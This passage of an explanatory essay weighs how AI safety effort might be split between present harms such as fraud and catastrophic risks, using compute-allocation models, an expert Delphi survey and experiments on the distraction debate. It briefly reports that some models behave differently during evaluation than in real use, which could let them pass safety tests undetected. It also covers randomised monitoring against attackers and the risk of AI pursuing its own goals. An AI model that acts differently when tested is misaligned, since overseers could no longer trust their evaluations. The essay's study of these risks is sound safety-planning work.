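Slower progress means more months of exposure at each level, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. With the original shares, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

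A regulator wants to reduce that chance under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability may arrive more than a year late. Taking the computing power from customers reduces their service but keeps AI advancing on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Halving research's share would delay the end of the period by about four months.

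Gan finds that the better source of computing power depends on how much customers can use once the period ends and capability research no longer needs its half. If they can use all of that half at once, delay hurts them a lot, and they do better to give up some service now. If they can't use it, delay hurts them little, and research should give up computing power too. The answer changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the total computing power.

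Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of computing power, with the increase taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If customers make the same total sacrifice but more of it comes early, the chance falls to 51%. Under that plan, safety research starts with over a third of the computing power and is back to 5% by the time AI is halfway through its advance. Early safety research is worth more because each additional unit of safety knowledge cuts the risk in every later month by the same proportion. Its value is therefore proportional to the total risk still ahead, which shrinks with time. Early cuts also hurt customers less, because there is less computing power to serve them then and the models are weaker.

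Slowing capability research as well improves this result by less than one percentage point. It helps more when customers can lose a much larger share of their services. If they can lose 69%, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers leaves a 30% risk. Allowing cuts to research too lowers the risk to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers can't use the computing power that research frees at the end.

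Who should give up computing power is sensitive to research's starting share. If research starts with more than 64%, it should give some up no matter how much customers could use later. If it starts with less than 42%, customers should give some up even if they can't use the freed capacity. Real developers fall on different sides of the 64% threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62% of its spending on computing power in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. These figures include free users and internal use, so research's own share may be lower. For OpenAI in 2025, Gan cites an estimate of about half.

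The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan treats as a choice about valuation. If it loses value faster than in the baseline, research should contribute in every case. The length of the period and the starting risk matter much less. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the same source is still cheaper, and early safety spending lowers the risk to about 14%. These percentages come from assumed risk curves for one regulated developer whose rival never reacts, so they are not a forecast of what a real policy would achieve.

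The model is relevant here because it treats the amount of computing power available for safety as something a developer or regulator can change. It does not divide that computing power among harms, or include fraud or biological misuse. If a developer nearly tripled the amount and used some of it for evaluations, biology and fraud teams would have less reason to compete, but the fraud team would be no better off if the whole increase went to research into loss of control.

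Outsiders can't easily check which of these has happened. As Gan reports, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and plans its use as a whole. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of research computing power went to safety relies on rough labels from a single week. A regulator would need much more detailed records to enforce a share for each kind of harm.

### When work on one harm changes another

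The teams in the example compete for slots, but the example leaves out spillovers, which are effects of work in one domain on harm in another. Suppose each unit of harm averted in C also averts half a unit in A. Then x teams in C avert a total of 3√x units instead of 2√x, and with unlimited slots the best split moves from 36, 9 and 4 teams to about 33, 8 and 8. Assigning 16 teams to C would be justified without any appeal to duty only if each unit averted there also averted about 1.3 units elsewhere. Someone who defends work on present harms because it also reduces catastrophic risk is making a claim about how large this spillover is.

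*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how such spillovers could arise. An existential risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens our response to one, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. In one pathway, the systems that choose what people see on social media spread false claims and deepen political divisions. Fewer people may then accept vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic, and legislatures may fail to pass laws against serious dangers. In another, rivalry between states over AI could lead developers to cut corners on safety, or could make a nuclear or biological war more likely. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government last indefinitely, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

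They put these links in a diagram, where rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider and surveillance affects one. They suggest that rivalry therefore deserves particular attention, but they call such deductions "speculative at best" because the diagram does not show how strong any link is.

The pathways are plausible, and they weaken the idea that present and catastrophic harms are separate problems. But they don't establish how much a team achieves by working on one pathway. A misinformation team reduces pandemic deaths only if it changes what enough people believe and those people then act differently. A funder who cares mainly about pandemics should compare that team with one that works on pandemics directly, which will often achieve more. The argument also covers only some present harms. None of the pathways starts with scams or biased hiring,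 so the argument doesn't support funding a fraud team.

Better estimates will take time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes current AI risk assessment as unable to capture the causes or full size of these risks. It notes that failures can cascade, especially where several AI agents interact. Models that gave each causal path a probability and a severity would let planners compare domains. For now, planners can only check how the split of effort changes across a range of assumed spillovers.

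Spillovers can also be harmful. Protecting one target may send criminals to another, so a return curve that ignores this overstates what the protection achieves. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning for this displacement with a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a way of using limited inspectors and an attacker observes it before choosing where to strike. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to schedule patrols.

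Suppose there are two routes for misusing a model, and one reviewer can watch only one at a time but stops any attack that uses it. A successful attack does 6 units of harm by the first route and 3 by the second. If the reviewer always watches the first, attackers use the second and do 3 units of harm. If the reviewer chooses at random each time, with a two-thirds chance of watching the first, the expected harm is 2 units whichever route attackers use.

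Kim and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers in this way across areas where people use AI, such as coding, medicine and law, rather than across kinds of harm. The proposal has no results yet and leaves open how to set the numbers so that rare disasters count properly. The method suits fraud and cyberattacks, where somebody chooses the target. For failures that nobody intends, the researchers use the attacker to represent the worst case, which may lead to more caution than the facts justify.

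Another harmful spillover occurs when safety research makes AI more capable, and Gan's fixed rules did badly in this case. In the tests without this spillover, the chosen rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule that someone who knew how safety research works could have picked. With the spillover, it fell short by up to 5.9 points if customers could use the freed computing power. Learning in advance whether the spillover existed would have removed that shortfall, but learning whether safety research was weak would not have reduced it. In this model at least, a planner gains more from studying side effects than from estimating the return curve more precisely.

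### Work that is useful in several futures

If nobody knows which domain will matter most, a planner might favour capacity that would be useful in any of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. They argue that these would help whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

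Their scenarios differ in when and how advanced AI arrives, so applying the advice to kinds of harm extends it beyond its original subject. It seems to fit some investments well. For example, people who know how to get reliable results from a language model can help test for biological misuse one year and fraud the next, but a laboratory for handling pathogens can't be reused in this way.

The researchers also give the main objection, that money spent on speculative scenarios can't address present problems. Someone can defend almost any safety project by pointing to a small chance of disaster. The researchers respond by favouring actions that do reasonably well in many futures, but this answer is incomplete because such actions can still be worse on average. Suppose three futures are equally likely. A general evaluation team averts 3 units of harm in each, while a specialist biology team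 averts 12 in one and nothing in the others. The specialists avert 4 units on average, so a planner who maximises expected benefit should choose them. The general team is better for a planner who most wants to avoid achieving nothing, or who can redirect it once the future becomes clearer.

General capacity is also scarce, so even if it is useful everywhere, someone still has to decide who gets it first. Sarma and colleagues say that independent evaluation organisations lack the resources to keep up with new models. They include RAND, their employer, in that group, so it would benefit if funders agreed. Their advice on timing may help to allocate the existing capacity. They want security measures to respond to a model's capabilities before its release, while help for displaced workers can follow observed changes in the economy. By the same reasoning, testing for biological misuse has to happen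 before release, whereas some work on fraud can wait for data on losses. Domains that need the same evaluators at different times don't have to compete for them.

### When a shared tool fails

When several domains share a safety tool, one failure can leave all of them unprotected. Suppose fraud, biology and loss of control each rely on a separate monitoring tool, and each tool has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If the domains share one tool with the same 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three lose protection is one in ten. The expected number of unprotected domains is 0.3 either way, so a planner who simply adds up harms has no reason to prefer one arrangement. But three failures may do more than three times the damage of one if they happen together, because the same security staff would have to deal with all of them.

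The risk worth accepting in a shared tool also depends on whether anyone would notice it failing. The seven-team tool described earlier raised the total from 49 units to 49.9. If it fails visibly, the other 42 teams can work without it and still avert 45.4 units, so the tool is worth building as long as its chance of failure is below about 20%. If it fails silently and the teams that trust it avert nothing, the chance of failure must be below about 2%.

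Evaluations can fail without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies and governments rely on them in part to decide whether to release a model, although tests vary in quality and can miss risks from new uses. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a widely used knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. If several teams used a test with this flaw, all of them would misjudge what the model can do. Kim and colleagues add that some models behave differently during evaluation than in real use. This one behavior could let a model pass tests for biology, fraud and loss of control.

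Sarma and colleagues recommend a portfolio of tests that lose their value at different rates. This is a sensible protection, but every independent method needs its own developers and slots. When slots are scarce, a planner should probably add a second method first where an unnoticed failure would do the most damage and is least likely to be discovered in some other way. For example, a missed warning about a biological weapon might go undiscovered until somebody used one, whereas bank customers soon notice missing savings.

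## What expert surveys say about which harms matter most

Every split so far has relied on invented return curves. A planner dividing a real budget could ask experts instead, as Saeri and colleagues did on a large scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and sharing reasons helps clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

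### The panel and its questions

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, nominations by other experts, a public form and professional networks. Each expert had worked in a relevant job for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 20% completed the survey. Over two-thirds of the panel worked at universities or other research organisations. Only 12 people worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

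The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks on the MIT list that they claimed to know about, so the number of qualified experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and the table shows three of them.

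| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
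| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest severity level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone.

The experts did this twice, once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

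### What the panel expected

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% by late 2030. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table includes all of those five except inequality and unemployment, which was at 11% after mitigation.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance after pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
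|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 |

Most of these figures come from Saeri and colleagues or are calculated from theirs by subtraction. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the trade publication PPC Land. Its article is wrong about which risk was the panel's most common concern, so those two figures may be less reliable.

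Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that risks of this size demand stronger controls. This supports putting more effort into AI safety overall, but it gives little help in dividing that effort, because 18 of the 24 risks exceed the 10% threshold.

The main ranking in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* uses mean severity instead of the chance of catastrophe. Mean severity is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic has a mean severity of 2.55.

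Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 under business as usual. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The top five are within 0.05 points of each other, but the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about 1.7 times the chance from false information.

Mean severity hides such differences because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, while another has an even chance of causing either substantial or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 4. But if substantial harm means 50 deaths, severe harm 10,000 and catastrophic harm 2 million, the second risk kills about 100 times as many people on average. Planners who want to avert the most harm should therefore not treat mean severity as expected harm. The chance of catastrophe has the opposite fault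 because it ignores every loss below the top level, so a risk certain to kill half a million people would score zero.

### Ranking by danger or by how much mitigation helps

The experts estimated that power centralisation was more likely than competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe under business as usual, at 18.0% compared with 16.6%. But they expected mitigation to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics more, by about 10 percentage points compared with 7 for power centralisation.

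Competitive dynamics contrast more sharply with environmental harm, which starts at about the same level but falls by only 5 points with mitigation. A funder who ranked risks by danger would treat the two alike, while one who ranked them by how much mitigation helps would put competitive dynamics far ahead. But dangerous capabilities come first or joint first in both rankings.

Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some of the most dangerous risks fell furthest. The experts may think that those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. The falls may also partly reflect where the risks started, since a risk that starts at 20% can fall further than one that starts at 10%. The study can't separate these explanations, but starting levels can't explain why competitive dynamics and environmental harm fell by different amounts, since they started within half a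 percentage point of each other.

The gap might still be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so even their order under business as usual is uncertain. Statistical tests showed that expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but did not cover whether it fell more for some risks than for others.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks 24 risks by how much mitigation lowers their mean severity, which seems to be what a planner wants to know. The reductions range only from 0.36 to 0.53 points, so small changes in the panel could reorder much of the list.

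### From a fall in risk to a marginal return

Our foundation wants to know the marginal return on its effort, meaning what its ten evaluators would change. Even a precise ranking of harms by how much they fall between the scenarios would not show this, but it would come closer than a ranking by severity. Severity describes the harm if nobody does anything new, whereas the fall at least describes a change that somebody's work might bring about.

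The study's most obvious omission is cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that the efforts the experts had in mind would cost $40 billion for competitive dynamics and $10 billion for environmental harm. Each billion dollars would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points for competitive dynamics and 0.5 points for environmental harm. Reducing environmental harm would be the better investment, although it would lower the chance by only half as much in total.

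The falls in risk are also the effect of a whole programme of work, while a funder usually pays for a small addition to one. If the first $5 billion spent on competitive dynamics produced nine points of the 10-point fall, another dollar would achieve very little. The scenario also has governments and organisations acting on all AI risks together, so part of the fall in one risk may come from work on another. For instance, slower competition between developers might give them more time to test for dangerous capabilities, in which case a foundation that paid only for those tests would not get the whole 10-point fall.

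The experts may not have had the same programme in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. Pilot testers took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, but one expert could still have imagined a binding treaty between governments and another a voluntary code for companies.

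This makes the five risks that stayed above 10% hard to interpret. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If that is right, reducing the risk may require competition law more than technical research. A planner could take the remaining 11% as a reason to spend more, since so much danger is left, or to spend less, since the measures the experts imagined achieved little. The right choice depends on whether some other measure would work better, which the survey did not cover. Saeri and colleagues say that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate might call for limiting deployment or helping society adapt.

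### What worries experts, and who they think should act

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%.

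This list differs from the severity ranking in places. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. The experts may have been reacting to well-publicised risks outside their own fields, or they may care about something that the severity scale leaves out. One expert chose misinformation, biased decisions and AI-driven scams because these harms are already happening and "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". That expert would probably side with the board member who wanted to protect fraud victims. But the remark could express either a belief about probability or a view about whom we should help first, and the expert's survey choices don't show which.

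The experts mostly agreed about responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI, as well as governments, regulators and standards bodies, a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They thought users and people affected by AI decisions were the most vulnerable, but usually gave affected people only 2 or 3 for responsibility.

Such ratings suggest that a large developer shouldn't ignore a whole class of harm, which may lend some support to domain-bounded duties. But the ratings are too uniform to determine how large each duty should be.

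The ratings also combine different grounds for a duty, because one number covers obligation, capability and causal influence. A developer might get a 5 because its product causes the harm or because nobody else has the skill to prevent it, and only the first reason resembles the duty of the factory that leaks solvent. Some experts rejected the general pattern. One compared AI developers to knife makers and argued that holding the maker more responsible than the user would only lead to blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues point out that better data would not settle such disagreements.

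### One label for deaths, money and lost rights

The panel counts both a loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people as catastrophic. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, which is 100 times as much. Two risks could therefore have the same chance of catastrophe although one threatens 100 times as much harm. The panel put that chance at 12% for both environmental harm and weapons after mitigation. If experts were mainly thinking of money for one and deaths for the other, a planner who gave the two risks equal weight would make a serious mistake. The published averages do not separate financial losses from deaths.

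The researchers first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" categories, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

Ordinary losses can also add up to a catastrophe on this scale. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. PPC Land quotes another expert, who observed that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. The loss would be $10 million, enough to count as substantial. Experts could decide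 for themselves whether to subtract the benefits.

A third expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that can make some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants and some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance may not cover, abandoning the formula might not save them. People dividing a safety budget need this comparison to estimate how much harm their spending would prevent.

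None of the scale's ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves, so experts who rated AI welfare had to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. The researchers warn against taking AI welfare's low rating as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

An AI-assisted pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding the probabilities of the two categories gives 42.5%, but if every catastrophe in one category is also in the other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 21.5%. Similarly, the 10- and 9-point reductions from mitigation might add up to 19 points, or they might be mostly the same reduction counted twice.

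If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the experts never estimated a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. For example, competition between developers is dangerous largely because it makes other failures more likely. Giving it a separate share of the budget based on its 16.6% figure could mean paying twice to avert the same disaster.

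Broad categories cause the opposite problem. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal's use of a commercial chatbot. The category has no separate figure for biological misuse, so the board member who wants all ten evaluators to work on biology can't cite the 21.0% as evidence.

### How far to trust the estimates

The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other AI experts. It was 68% men, and 79% of the panelists who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Only two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

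If all the experts doubled the true probabilities, the planner would overestimate the total danger but could still rank the risks correctly. The ranking goes wrong if some groups exaggerate more than others, which could have happened in this study because each risk had a different group of raters. The 34 people with expertise in environmental harm may use the scale differently from the 125 who know about AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers could have checked for this by having every expert rate the same few risks.

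Comparisons with forecasters give only limited support to the panel's estimates. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but a forecast of 1% would meet that standard where the panel said 10%. Forecasters in tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those figures are hard to compare because the threshold for a catastrophe in one tournament was 800 million deaths instead of one million. Earlier research has also found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do.

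Waiting until late 2030 will help only a little in judging the panel's estimates. A risk with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then has a 90% chance of not causing one, so the absence of a catastrophe from any single risk would be weak evidence that a 10% estimate was too high. If none of the 18 risks has caused one, that would be stronger evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. But if the risks tend to occur together, that evidence would be much weaker than it looks.

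Averages can also hide disagreements that matter for spending. Saeri and colleagues showed panel members a summary of comments about AI pursuing its own goals. Some experts thought the danger was real but doubted that current methods would reduce it by much, and one wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals emerge. Others thought the risk was implausible because today's systems have no goals of their own. Both groups might expect little from another dollar of research, for opposite reasons. The average chance of 9% after mitigation doesn't show this split, and a planner who uses the 8-point fall to estimate what spending can achieve might be relying on a third group that expects mitigation to help more.

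Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable different measures are. To help with a budget, its questions would have to specify a project and a price. For example, experts could estimate how much ten more evaluators would reduce losses from voice-cloning scams over two years, and how much the same ten would reduce the chance of a biological attack. They could check only the scam estimate against real losses. For the biological estimate, they would have to set out each step from a test result to a less likely attack, so that a planner could at least see where they disagree.

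## Experiments and arguments on whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harm

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the tension between these two concerns was already several years old. The survey expert who put scams and biased decisions first because they are already happening was taking a side in this dispute.

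This objection is known as the distraction argument. For someone dividing a budget, it is the claim that effort on catastrophic risks crowds out effort that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

### Four things that could be crowded out

Public attention, political agendas, research staff and money are all limited, but in different ways. A newspaper reader can worry about both scams and extinction. A parliament has only so many days for debate, a researcher can take only one full-time job, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. So attention to catastrophic risk could crowd out present harm severely among funders and not at all among readers, or the reverse.

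Each version also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because the share and number of teams working on present harms can't show on their own whether that work was crowded out. Suppose 20 of 49 teams work on present harms, and alarm about catastrophe then brings in money for 30 more teams, all working on loss of control. The share working on present harms falls from 41% to 25%, but the number is still 20. If five of the new teams would have worked on fraud without the alarm, then it has crowded out five teams' work on present harms, even though the number working on them never fell.

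### The critics' case

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), argues that the AI safety movement has used political and financial influence to turn governments away from harms that affect the public now. The paper also describes how research could turn away from these harms. Company safety policies determine which tests developers build, and those tests influence which research can get funded and published. On this view, a harm that company policies leave out gradually loses researchers too.

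Silva's deeper objection is that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed rather than on how severe the harm is. Discrimination against Black people in health care, hiring and policing has done enormous cumulative damage, yet researchers usually classify it as "bias". The objection is partly about fairness, so showing that another danger is larger in total would not answer it.

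Bristow and colleagues collect the complaints of two stereotyped camps, "Ethics", which is concerned with social harms, and "Alignment", which is concerned with uncontrollable AI. They argue that real people's views don't divide so neatly. The Ethics camp complains that Alignment is better at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential positions and shaping how governments respond. Many people who warned about algorithmic harms have struggled to attract funding, and some have suffered professionally for speaking out. Some in the Alignment camp deny that resources are imbalanced. Bristow and colleagues don't give spending figures for either camp, so readers can't judge the size of the gap.

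Critics also point out that talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investment, and lets executives call for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. Catastrophic risks may also draw attention because they are vivid. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments make catastrophes from advanced AI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

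Alignment researchers also complain that working only on today's algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that waiting to address the danger until AI matches human abilities could be too late, just as it would have been a mistake to delay action on COVID-19 until we fully understood it. This is a good reason to start work on catastrophic risks now, but it doesn't show that the staff for that work should come from fraud teams.

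Bristow and colleagues think the two camps, Alignment and Ethics, disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. They also find a difference in values. Alignment tends to count benefits to the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens. The two board members in our foundation disagree in much the same way. Because of these differences, proof that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harm would not end the dispute. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely could accept that work on it takes staff from work on fraud and say that it should.

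### Whether both can be pursued at once

The most common reply is that we can work on both. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten our species. Many experts put the risk far higher, so Price considers it reckless to dismiss their concern.

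This is a strong answer to the demand that people stop discussing catastrophe, but a weak one to the complaint about resources. We can use Price's principle to decide which dangers deserve some attention, but not whether loss of control should get one or nine of the foundation's ten evaluators. Price acknowledges that limited time and money force a choice, and recommends planning for both kinds of risk together to avoid inefficient specialisation. By doing so, the foundation may find tests that serve both, but it would still have to decide how to divide its evaluators.

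### What headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence concerns public attention. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

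The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. They started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

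Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
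|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

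The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, although the effect was weaker when Study 3 used a ten-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction remains possible, but a fall of 0.42 points looks unlikely. The studies differed, though. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while participants in Study 3 rated all the statements.

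The experiments tested a short exposure, and five headlines in one sitting may affect people less than years of news coverage. By 2024, participants had also had more than a year to read about AI and extinction, so if that coverage had already distracted people from present harms, the control group would have been distracted too.

A more basic limit is that ratings don't force people to choose between harms. A participant can give both fraud and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister with one free slot in the legislative timetable has to pick one. The studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction claim by the ratings. Their results are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias, but the studies did not test what parliaments, universities or funders do.

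### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address institutions more directly. They reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI. Its second premise is that these effects would distract from real harm today. The argument is valid, so they test its premises by asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

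They agree that investment has risen sharply, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about catastrophic risk. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Executives are prominent in policy debates, but the philosophers reply that executives have long dominated such debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also argue that a wider range of dangers strengthens the case for regulation now. The second argument is plausible for rules that cover both kinds of harm, such as a duty to report accidents, but less so for rules that apply only to the largest models.

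For the third effect, they find little evidence that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to limit discussion of harm altogether. Still, two incidents can't show what companies usually do.

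The evidence on politicians is similar. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians had not abandoned present harms, but not how much more they might otherwise have done. The Newsom example is also out of date, because Silva cites 2025 publications from the governors' offices of California and New York as part of a shift towards catastrophic risk.

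Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that more attention to one topic does not always mean less for another. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of existential risk increased. Grunewald's evidence included Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. Swoboda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and concede that some trade-offs probably exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about loss of control.

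The seven philosophers conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That seems right for the argument they reconstructed, but crowding out could also happen in ways the four effects leave out. A graduate student might study loss of control rather than fairness because the fellowships pay better, or a developer might use its few testing slots for biological risks. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

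### What publication records show

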